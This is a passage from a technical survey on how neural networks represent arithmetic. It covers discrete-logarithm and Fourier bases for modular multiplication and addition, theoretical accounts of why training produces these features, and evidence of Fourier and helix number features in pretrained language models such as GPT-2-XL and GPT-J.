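Another of their experiments pointed towards the simpler description. They froze the attention and hidden layers of a trained network and trained only a new embedding and output matrix for a different operation. Layers from an addition network worked for multiplication, and layers from a multiplication network made addition faster to learn. Frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two operations. Furuta and colleagues inferred that the operations need different representations but might share an algorithm. Discrete logarithms would explain both results,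 because renaming the symbols affects only the embedding and output matrices, and layers that combine angles can work with steps of 1/96 of a turn as well as 1/97. The test was not very reliable, though, since layers from a subtraction network failed even when the new task was subtraction.

In the same year, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), including Gromov, supplied the missing formula in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*. In their solution, each neuron's weights are waves in the discrete logarithms of the inputs and the answer. They then trained a network to multiply modulo 97 and found that its neurons were strongly periodic once the weights were reordered by discrete logarithm. Their formula uses every frequency in the multiplicative basis, with one frequency per neuron. This density comes from the solution rather than from the analyst's basis, and an analyst can recognise it by looking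 at one neuron at a time.

### The Discrete-Log Clock

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, compared the two bases on a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Nguyen used the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. Excluding 0 left 12,544 input pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorised these within about 500 epochs and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

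| Measure | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a single frequency dominates. The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, and 96.9% of the neurons are tuned to a single frequency. Nguyen concluded that the network turns each number into its discrete logarithm and adds the logarithms with the Clock algorithm.

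The comparison is slightly flawed because Nguyen's additive waves repeat every 112 steps instead of every 113. They are not quite the basis of addition modulo 113, so the Gauss-sum argument applies to them only approximately. Furuta and colleagues used waves of the correct length. Nguyen also lists Doshi and colleagues among those who missed the structure by using the additive transform, but Doshi and colleagues had first reordered their weights by discrete logarithm.

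The spectra don't establish the algorithm, because a network that used the Pizza algorithm on the logarithms would store the same circles. Nguyen also reports no ablations, but the key frequencies suggest a precise one. Three of the four are even, so their waves have the same value at *c* and 113 − *c*. If the network relies on these four frequencies alone, removing 47, the odd one, should leave it unable to distinguish those two answers.

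Nguyen found sparse multiplicative spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. About 80% of the networks trained modulo 113 with different random seeds showed the mechanism, and it is still unexplained what the others do.

Two months earlier, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) had reported the same contrast with a different method, examining how a trained network responds to small changes in its weights. For multiplication, the response showed no structure in the additive basis, but in the discrete-log basis it had a single peak at frequency 29 and was 5.9 times more concentrated. This result comes from one random seed.

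Theory had predicted the basis before Nguyen's work. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm meant for any finite group, including the multiplicative group, and Doshi and colleagues had worked out explicit weights. Nguyen's main contribution was to show that the dense spectrum of a transformer trained on modular multiplication is compatible with the simple structure known from addition.

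### Multiplication without inverses

If the modulus is not prime, some numbers besides 0 have no inverse. Modulo 15, 3 × 4 and 3 × 14 both equal 12, so the product and the factor 3 do not determine the other factor. The scoring step in Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm needs an inverse for every possible answer, so it cannot work here without changes.

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) proposed to restore inverses locally. They sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6, this gives the classes {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. In the class {2, 4}, 4 acts as the identity, because 4 × 2 = 8 ≡ 2 and 4 × 4 = 16 ≡ 4, and 2 is its own inverse, because 2 × 2 = 4. Each of these classes is a small group with its own identity and inverses, and therefore has its own characters.

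This works for every square-free modulus, meaning one not divisible by any square larger than 1. It fails modulo 4, because 2 × 2 = 0 is outside the class of 2. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The 165 numbers fall into eight classes. The characters of all eight classes, each set to 0 outside its own class, together form a basis for all functions on the inputs. The algorithm they propose first determines the class of the product, then scores the answers in that class using their local inverses. For 4 × 3 modulo 15, the product's class is {3, 6, 9, 12}, whose identity is 6. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36 ≡ 6 (mod 15). To test the answer 12, the algorithm multiplies 4 × 3 by this inverse, gets the identity 6, and gives 12 the top score.

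The embedding is consistent with this. In the largest class, with 80 numbers, 8 of the 79 frequencies held 97% of the spectral energy. The result was less striking in a class of eight numbers, where 4 of the 7 frequencies held 99%. Each class also occupied fewer dimensions than random sets of the same number of symbols. When Chen and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the symbols in their usual order, they saw some periodic bands but could not connect them to the task.

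They then fitted the logits with the characters of the key frequencies:

| Greatest common divisor of the answer with 165 | Numbers in the class | Variance in the logits explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 86.8% |
| 33 | 4 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 99.4% |

These figures cover only the possible answers within the correct class, so they do not test how the network rules out the other classes. The highest figure is the least informative because, with two candidates, it mostly means that the right answer scores higher than the other by a steady margin. In the largest class, which is the hardest test, the characters leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational and do not settle how the hidden layer combines the inputs.

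They also found that different classes share frequencies. For example, the classes for 3 and 5 use the same waves in the logarithm modulo 11. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network builds its larger classes from smaller ones. It may instead not work class by class at all. The remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 determine a number modulo 165, and multiplication acts on each remainder separately. A network could store waves in the logarithm of each remainder, plus a marker for remainders of zero. Such a network would show the same shared frequencies and the same boundaries between classes without first identifying the class of the product.

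### Sparsity as a criterion for choosing a basis

So a dense spectrum may only mean that the analyst has chosen the wrong basis. The opposite mistake, trying bases until the spectrum looks sparse, is also easy to make here, because the 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113 can be put in 112! orders, each with its own Fourier basis. If an analyst orders normally distributed random numbers so that they rise to a maximum and then fall, one wave explains about 90% of their variance.

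The discrete-log order avoids this problem because the multiplication table determines it, so Nguyen had no choices left that could have improved the fit.

When theory suggests several candidate bases, or none, the analysis needs a control. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measures whether a language model reads a feature from only a few of its hidden units, then repeats the measurement after random rotations of the basis. In every model tested, the readouts were sparser in the original basis than in the rotated ones. The equivalent control for modular arithmetic would be to repeat the analysis with the symbols in random orders. An analyst who has tried 20 bases should compare the best of them with the best of 20 random ones, because trying more bases tends to raise the highest score.

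A whole network may also need more than one basis. For a² + b², *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* found no one-dimensional wave basis that captured the structure. Furuta and colleagues found a cosine-biased embedding, as in multiplication, and a sparse output matrix, as in addition. They read this as a superposition of the patterns for the two operations.

The formula that Gromov had already given for this task suggests a simpler reason. Its first layer stores waves in *a*², and its output layer stores ordinary additive waves. Since *a* and −*a* have the same square, waves in *a*² consist only of additive cosines. They are also dense, because

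ka² − ma = k(a − m/2k)² − m²/4k

modulo *p*. Changing *m* only shifts *a* and multiplies the sum by a number of length 1, so the coefficient again has the same size at every frequency. The dense embedding therefore need not have anything to do with multiplication. Waves in *a*² also cannot form a basis for all functions of *a*, because they never distinguish *a* from −*a*.

In these examples, the task becomes addition once someone relabels the inputs and the answer. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks reliably generalise on tasks of this kind, and their experiments suggest that a small change to the task can prevent generalisation. A network reached 100% accuracy on unseen questions for (4a + b²)³ modulo 97, but only 2.27% after they added the term *ab*. Furuta and colleagues, however, got transformers to generalise on a² + ab + b² when they trained on 80% of the questions. Without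 a known relabelling for such a task, an analyst doesn't know which basis to try next, so a dense spectrum could mean either that the basis is wrong or that the network has no simple structure.

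## Deriving the learned basis from the training process

A basis can make a task easy without being the one that training finds. To explain why networks that add modulo *p* learn waves instead of magnitudes, we need an argument about gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Several groups have produced such arguments since 2023, all after Nanda and colleagues had seen the waves in a trained network. Most concern a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, because squares are easier to analyse than ReLUs.

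### Weights written down by hand

Gromov wrote down weights that let a network add modulo *p* without any training. Each hidden neuron has a frequency *k*, with ω = 2πk/p, and two phases, φ and ψ. Its weight is cos(ωa + φ) for the first input *a* and cos(ωb + ψ) for the second input *b*. The neuron adds these two numbers and squares the sum. Its weight to the output for answer *c* is cos(ωc + φ + ψ).

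With A = ωa + φ and B = ωb + ψ, squaring gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

Only the last term depends on *a* + *b*. The neuron's contribution to the logit for *c* is this whole expression times cos(ωc + φ + ψ). Since cos x · cos y = ½ cos(x − y) + ½ cos(x + y), it consists of nine waves:

| Wave in | Size | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| **a + b − c** | **½** | **none** |
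| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ + 2ψ |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2ψ |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ − ψ |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ + ψ |
| 2b − c | ¼ | ψ − φ |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ + 3ψ |
| c | 1 | φ + ψ |

The wave in a + b − c is the Clock score, and its phases cancel because the output phase is the sum of the input phases. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases φ and ψ are spread evenly and independently around the circle, each unwanted wave is positive in some neurons and negative in others. The unwanted waves then nearly cancel in the sum, while the wanted wave adds up. Gromov's solution uses every frequency. Summing cos ωs over all frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 when *s* is 0 and −½ for every other *s*, so the right answer gets the highest score and all the wrong answers get the same lower one.

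Random phases cancel only approximately, and the solution becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Well-chosen phases can cancel exactly with eight neurons per frequency. The Clock score is a sum of four products, such as cos ωa · cos ωb · cos ωc, and each product can be computed with two squaring neurons because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, which gives eight neurons in total.

The cancellation also requires separate weights for the two inputs. If the inputs share their weights, φ equals ψ, and the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c also have no phase left, so they survive at half the strength of the wanted wave. This explains the spurious peaks at 2*a* and 2*b* in the idealised network of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*.

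Gromov also trained networks, and their weights came close to the formula. The output phases nearly matched the sums of the input phases, and the unwanted waves cancelled better than with random phases. Plain gradient descent achieved this without weight decay. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers and reports similar weights in a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11.

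This agreement doesn't explain why training produces the formula rather than another solution. For example, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs weights for the same kind of network that fit every question but are not sparse in the Fourier basis.

### The largest margin for a given amount of weight

Morwani and colleagues sought to explain the learned basis through the network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the highest wrong answer on the question where that lead is smallest. Doubling all the weights of a squaring network multiplies every logit by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks with the same total weight. Wei and colleagues proved that when training minimises the usual loss plus a small penalty on the size of the weights, the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty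 shrinks to zero.

For addition modulo a prime *p*, Morwani and colleagues found that in the largest-margin networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Gromov had imposed the phase condition by hand, but Morwani and colleagues derived it from maximizing the margin. For p = 113, the required width is 448 neurons, or eight for each of the 56 frequencies.

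The proof first replaces the highest wrong answer with the average wrong answer, which allows it to treat each neuron separately. If *u* and *v* are a neuron's input weights and *w* its output weights, its average contribution to the lead is proportional to

Σ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k), summed over all nonzero k.

A sum of triple products is larger when a neuron concentrates its weight on fewer frequencies. If a neuron divides a fixed squared norm equally among *K* frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √K and each product by a factor of K√K. The *K* products then add up to 1/√K of what a single frequency would give, which is 71% for two frequencies and 13% for all 56.

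The network as a whole, by contrast, has to spread across frequencies. The average wrong-answer score can replace the highest one only if all the wrong answers score the same. Scores that are high for the right answer and equal for all others form a spike plus a constant, and a spike contains every frequency at equal strength.

That second prediction depends on an unusual penalty, the cube of each neuron's length. Doubling a neuron's length multiplies both its contribution to the output and its penalty by eight, so one large neuron incurs no less penalty than several small ones that contribute the same amount. Ordinary weight decay penalises squares, so doubling the length would only quadruple the penalty, which favours a few large neurons. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, however, ordinary weight decay is neutral, because doubling the weights only quadruples the output. A trainable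 embedding adds another factor to the output, so weight decay again favours a few large neurons. This may be why the simplest networks use all frequencies, while transformers and other networks with trainable embeddings use only a handful, but the theorem does not cover those networks.

In experiments, squaring networks trained with the cubic penalty approached the predicted margin, and nearly all of each neuron's input weights lay at one frequency. In a ReLU network trained modulo 71 with ordinary weight decay, about 90% of a typical neuron's input weights lay at one frequency.

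Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for groups whose irreps are all real. Each neuron uses a single irrep, and for permutations of up to five objects, every irrep except the trivial one appears in the network. For five objects, the theorem requires 2 × (1 + 64 + 64 + 125 + 125 + 216) = 1,190 neurons. The networks in which Chughtai and colleagues saw only a few irreps had 128 neurons, so they don't contradict the theorem.

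The margin argument describes the best solution but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it. It also assumes training on the full table of questions, which leaves none to generalise to. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) connects the margin to unseen questions for squaring networks trained on only *n* questions. With high probability, the error rate is at most the share of training questions with a lead below γ, plus a term that grows like

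√(p/n) · ∛(h² r³/γ),

where *h* is the number of neurons and *r* limits the size of the weights. A network that gets a larger lead from weights of the same size therefore has a better guarantee. For the cosine solution with about 4*p* neurons, γ/r³ is proportional to *h*. Apart from logarithms, the number of training questions then has to grow only slightly faster than p^(5/3), while the full table grows as p².

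### Competition between frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyzes how the weights change during training. Its theory covers squaring networks that train on the full table, share their weights between the two inputs, and start with very small weights. While the logits are small, the network gives every answer a probability close to 1/p. During this phase, gradient descent increases the average lead, the quantity used in the first step of the margin proof, and each neuron evolves independently.

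A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. For each frequency, let α be the size of the input wave, β the size of the output wave, and δ the mismatch between their phases, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. To a good approximation,

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos δ

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos δ.

Each frequency has its own pair of equations, so the frequencies compete only in how fast they grow. Because the dynamics also keep α²β · sin δ constant, the mismatch δ shrinks towards zero as the waves grow, and so training produces the phase condition by itself.

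The growth is faster than exponential, so small initial differences become very large. Suppose a neuron has two waves with perfectly matched phases, and one starts 10% smaller than the other. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only about ninefold. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. In this model, an analyst could therefore predict a neuron's final frequency from its starting weights.

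In an experiment modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons in a ReLU network settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. Replacing the ReLU in the trained network with the absolute value or the second, fourth or eighth power left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with *x* or *x*³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of random guessing. The network evidently relies on the part of the ReLU that treats *x* and −*x* alike, which is a good reason to expect the theory for square activations to carry over. The match is imperfect because ReLU neurons also pick up small waves at multiples of their main frequency. Networks with square activations are often unstable in training because a few neurons outgrow the rest.

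The proofs cover only the start of training, before the weights have grown much. For grokking, the evidence is experimental. A network trained with weight decay on 75% of the questions modulo 23 went through three stages. In the first, it memorised the training questions, and its neurons were already starting to favour single frequencies. It also got about 70% of the unseen questions right, but only those it had seen in the other order, because it could not distinguish *a* + *b* from *b* + *a*. In the second stage, the weights kept growing while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies, and the loss on unseen questions dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay dominated, and accuracy on unseen questions rose slowly to 100%.

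### One irrep per neuron in any finite group

In June 2026, He and colleagues, largely the same team, extended this analysis to all finite groups. Their network has separate weights for the two inputs. They keep each weight vector at length 1 and multiply the output by a small constant, so the logits stay small. They prove that, from a random start, each neuron will with probability one end up with a single nontrivial irrep (plus its complex conjugate, if different). Each of the neuron's three weight vectors then has a rank-one matrix of Fourier coefficients at that irrep, and the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices.

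A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, so describing it takes about 2*d* numbers instead of *d*². If the irrep ρ is real, each weight vector has the form x · ρ(g)y for two fixed vectors *x* and *y*. Wu and colleagues had found the same form in trained ReLU networks, where the input weights were wᵢ · ρ(a)u and u · ρ(b)wⱼ. The theorem also reproduces their output weights, because multiplying the two input matrices eliminates *u* and leaves wᵢ · ρ(c)wⱼ. But it doesn't determine the directions of these vectors, so it doesn't explain why all neurons in Wu and colleagues' circuit share the same *u*, or why the irrep shuffles the other vectors among a few positions, which makes the neurons constant on cosets.

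The proof treats training as ascent on a sum over irreps of d · tr(ξ̂\* θ̂₂ θ̂₁), where θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the input matrices, ξ̂ is the output matrix and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. This sum is the matrix version of the triple products in the margin argument. Training can stop only at points where the gradient is zero. Some of these points can be reached only from starting weights that random initialization has zero probability of producing. At others, including all those with several irreps or a rank above one, the sum still increases in some direction, and training from random weights almost never converges there. The only remaining points are those with one irrep and rank one.

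The theorem applies to a simplified loss that approximates the real one when the logits are small. For any fixed training time, a small enough output scale keeps the real weights close to the path they would follow under the simplified loss, but the bound on the gap grows exponentially with time. The theorem also describes each neuron separately. He and colleagues prove that many such neurons together give the right answers if the group is commutative, but they rely on experiments for other groups.

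In a network trained on the permutations of four objects, more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps, even though lower-dimensional irreps have higher peaks. Random starting weights put more of their strength into higher-dimensional irreps, which have more matrix entries, and He and colleagues conclude that this initial advantage matters more than the height of the peaks.

### The order of learning in longer sequences

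Marchetti and colleagues asked which irrep a network learns first. They studied products of *k* group elements in networks with one hidden layer, a mean squared error loss and starting weights close to zero. The loss of such a network falls in steps. At each step, some neurons that had been almost silent start to grow, all with the same irrep. The next irrep to appear is the one with the highest value of

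‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·d)^((k−1)/2).

Here *x* is the vector that encodes the group elements, ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest factor by which the coefficient of *x* at ρ can stretch a vector, and *d* is the irrep's dimension. *C* is 1 for real irreps and 2 for others. With one-hot inputs, the numerator is always 1, so smaller irreps come first. A real four-dimensional irrep scores half as much as a one-dimensional one when there are two elements to multiply, but only a sixteenth as much when there are five. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments, which used only two elements, had trouble detecting the order.

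This is compatible with the preference for larger irreps that He and colleagues saw, because an irrep can appear first and still end up with fewer neurons. For addition modulo a prime with one-hot inputs, all frequencies have the same score, and the theorem does not cover ties. But if the encoding gives the frequencies different strengths, an analyst can compute the order in which they appear before training. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks that followed the predicted order, but their proof assumes that neurons keep to their irrep once they start growing. Marchetti and colleagues observed this but did not prove it.

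Longer sequences need much wider networks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the margin argument to sums of *k* numbers and found that 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons are enough. They trained a network of that width, 2,944 neurons, to add four numbers modulo 47. Almost every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. A construction by Marchetti and colleagues uses fewer neurons, (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · (p − 1)/2. Modulo 113, it uses 336 neurons for two numbers and 5,376 for five, compared with 28,672 for five in the construction by Li and colleagues.

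Marchetti and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer needs, in general, a width that grows exponentially with *k*. Networks that combine two elements at a time avoid this. A recurrent network can combine elements one after another without its width growing with *k*, while a network that combines them in pairs over about log₂ *k* layers needs width only proportional to *k*. Marchetti and colleagues built these solutions by hand and have no proof that training finds them, but recurrent networks they trained did develop weights that mostly keep the irreps separate, as the hand-built ones do.

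### From training data to Fourier modes

The gradient-flow proofs start by writing the weights in the Fourier basis, so they assume the analyst already knows which basis to use. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the basis from statistics of the training data. When the weights are small, the gradient depends on the data mainly through a few conditional probabilities, including the probability of each answer given one of the inputs and the joint probability of the second input and the answer given the first.

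For modular addition, knowing only one input leaves all *p* answers equally likely, so the corresponding part of the gradient vanishes. The joint probabilities for a given *a* form a table with 1/*p* wherever c = a + b and 0 elsewhere. This table is 1/*p* times the matrix that cyclically shifts a list by *a* steps. As in Bamieh's derivation, the patterns that every shift only rescales are the complex exponentials of the Fourier basis. In this basis, the weight equations split into a separate set for each frequency, and products again drive the growth.

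In principle, an analyst could follow this procedure without knowing any group theory. Wang and colleagues also applied it to XOR, which compares two strings of bits position by position, and found the predicted frequencies in trained networks. But XOR is a group operation, so representation theory would have given the same basis.

The method also suggests an answer to the objection that ordinary addition is a convolution too. Without the wrap-around, a larger *a* makes larger sums more likely, so a single input gives information about the answer. In a network with small weights and an activation function that isn't flat at zero, this information affects the gradient more than the joint probabilities do. Neighbouring inputs have almost the same distribution of sums and so receive almost the same updates, which favours weights that change smoothly with the size of the number. Modular and ordinary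 addition should therefore start training differently. Wang and colleagues don't analyse ordinary addition, and the first updates don't determine where training ends.

Their equations give weight decay the role of a threshold, since a wave survives only if it grows before the decay eliminates it. They tested this on 80% of the addition table with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random numbers:

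| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | memorises everything, 0% on unseen questions |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% on correct labels, random labels and unseen questions |
| 0.0005 | learns addition and forgets the random labels |
| 0.001 | fails to learn |

### A neuron that keeps every frequency

The proofs rest on similar assumptions. All of them use one-hot inputs, except that Marchetti and colleagues also allow other encodings.

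| Source | Activation | Training data | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | square | full table | at least 4(p − 1) neurons, cubic penalty, best possible solution |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | square | full table | small logits, start of training |
| He and colleagues | square | full table | small logits, weight vectors of fixed length |
| Marchetti and colleagues | polynomial of degree *k* | all sequences | starting weights near zero |
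| Wang and colleagues | smooth near zero | full table, with an estimate for samples | small weights |

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that the choice of activation matters. The paper considers a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay. One neuron cannot solve the task, and Memana proves that, for any prime *p* from 5 upwards, it is not guaranteed to end up with a single frequency either, even if it is active on at least one input at the start.

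In the counterexample, the neuron is active only on the question 0 + 0. Let *s* be its activation there. Its output weight for the right answer is lower than those for the wrong answers by a gap *g*, so the neuron makes the network's answer worse. Training corrects this by reducing both *s* and *g*, while g² − s² · p/(2(p − 1)) stays constant. If this quantity is positive at the start, *s* reaches zero while *g* is still positive. The neuron is then inactive on every question, and its weights never change again.

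Its input weights now have one value at 0 and another at all other numbers, so they are a spike plus a constant, and the output weights have the same shape. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies therefore has the same share, 2/(p − 1), which is less than 2% when p = 113. Slightly different starting weights also fail to settle on a single frequency, so this outcome has a nonzero probability when the starting weights are random.

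An appendix that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited gives stronger versions. In one, the neuron stays active and memorises a single question, and its weights again approach equal shares. Others cover gradient descent with fixed steps and smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for all negative inputs. The question is still open for functions that are positive everywhere, such as softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

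As Memana points out, the margin theorem requires a network wider than a single neuron. The counterexample conflicts with the gradient-flow results because a ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, while a square is flat only at zero. Width does not explain this conflict, since the neurons in those results develop independently while the logits are small. Weight size does not explain it either, since the counterexample still works if all the starting weights are scaled down by the same factor. The theorems about squaring neurons still hold, but they do not imply that every active ReLU neuron ends up with a single frequency.

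Memana's main construction is also extremely unlikely to occur by chance. Modulo 113, it requires exactly one of the 12,769 sums of input weights to be positive at initialization, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ if the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Neurons can become inactive in other ways, but a wide network can still work without a few of them, and in the experiment modulo 23, each of the 512 ReLU neurons learned a single frequency. A theorem for ReLU networks could therefore still hold with high probability, or for most neurons in a wide network.

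## Integer addition in pretrained language models

Ordinary addition has no modulus, so the choice of basis is much less constrained than in modular addition. The integers form an infinite group under addition. Rotating the plane by a fixed angle per unit gives a representation of this group for any angle, so waves of any period are candidates. Magnitude is also a candidate, because the matrices with rows (1, *n*) and (0, 1) form another representation, in which multiplying the matrices for *a* and *b* gives the matrix for *a* + *b*. A network could store numbers on circles, on a line or on both, and the group structure alone does not determine which.

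An analyst can use decimal notation to choose candidate Fourier periods before looking inside a language model. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it follows addition modulo 10, whose Fourier basis has waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The last two digits likewise follow addition modulo 100.

A language model doesn't necessarily receive a number as separate digits. Many models have a single token for each number up to a few hundred. Each token is input as a one-hot vector, so the input doesn't encode that 108 ends in 8. Any decimal structure in such a model's embeddings must come from its training text.

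### Low and high frequencies in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, with the questions worded in five ways. It then answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which is a hidden layer of neurons. Both add their outputs to a running vector. Zhou and colleagues multiplied each output by the model's final matrix to find how much that output raised or lowered the logit of every number from 0 to 520. They applied the Fourier transform to these values. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 had its strongest high-frequency waves at periods 5 and 10. Other parts of the model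 raised the logits of all the numbers near 108. Adding the five largest waves in the final logits was enough to pick out 108.

Across the test questions, the high-frequency spikes were at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Of the five periods that decimal notation suggests for the last digit, only 3.33 is missing. The MLPs also had strong low-frequency waves, while the attention outputs did not.

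Zhou and colleagues then removed either the low or the high frequencies, with the boundary at a period of about 10.4, and measured the accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| low frequencies | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| high frequencies | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still ended in the right digit. Without high frequencies in attention, they were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly does the modular part. But the bottom row shows that the two overlap. Removing the high frequencies lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points in the MLPs and 21 in attention, but by 73 in both together, so the MLPs must have been making up for much of what attention lost.

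When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from random weights, without pretraining, it reached only 94.44% accuracy. Neither its embeddings nor its layers' outputs had high-frequency spikes, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The model relied on a rough estimate of size, which supports the objection that a network would represent ordinary addition by magnitude.

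A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings and trained only the other weights, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. Pretrained embeddings contain more than Fourier features, so this comparison alone can't show that those features caused the improvement. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a later, more direct experiment in which building Fourier features into the embeddings by hand improved the learning of arithmetic.

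Zhou and colleagues found spikes at the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they did not fine-tune but prompted with four worked examples. For closed models, they could examine only the errors. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. This is weak evidence that these models use periodic features, because a model that added digit by digit and got the tens digit wrong would make the same errors.

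### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without fine-tuning them. Of the 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose neurons are simpler.

After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for different numbers had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 varied most was also nearly linear in the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two observations in one formula for the vector of a number *a*:

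h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

Linear regression gives the matrix *C*. A line plus one circle traces a helix, so the full combination is called a generalised helix. It has nine functions, although the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum, replaced the first number's vector with the helix's approximation of another number's vector, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. They repeated this with the other number's actual vector, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no line, and a degree-nine polynomial fit. The table shows the rise at the best layer for each method, for addition and five other tasks.

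| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

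For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual vector, compared with about 74% for the same number of principal components, even though the principal components come from the model's own activations. They capture the directions in which the activations vary most, which need not be the directions the model uses to add. The principal components beat the helix on the last three tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors may contain structure that the helix misses.

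To check whether the basis would make any data look sparse, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order. Patching in this helix had no effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

The spectrum alone was less reliable. A spike at period 2 appeared in the Fourier transform of the vectors for 360 numbers but vanished with 361 numbers, since the Fourier basis for an odd number of points has no wave of period exactly 2. The case for period 2 therefore rests on the patching and on neurons that respond to that period.

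### What the line contributes

The helix gives the magnitude objection some support, since one of its parts, the line, represents magnitude. In the patching experiments, the line adds less than five percentage points to the 82% that the circles recover alone, but this understates the role of magnitude because the circle of period 100 also represents it. Between 0 and 99, the sine of that period has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the line and this sine occupy similar directions in GPT-J. The degree-nine polynomial, which recovers 37%, is a better guide to what magnitude can do alone, because it cannot rise and fall every 2, 5 or 10 numbers across this range.

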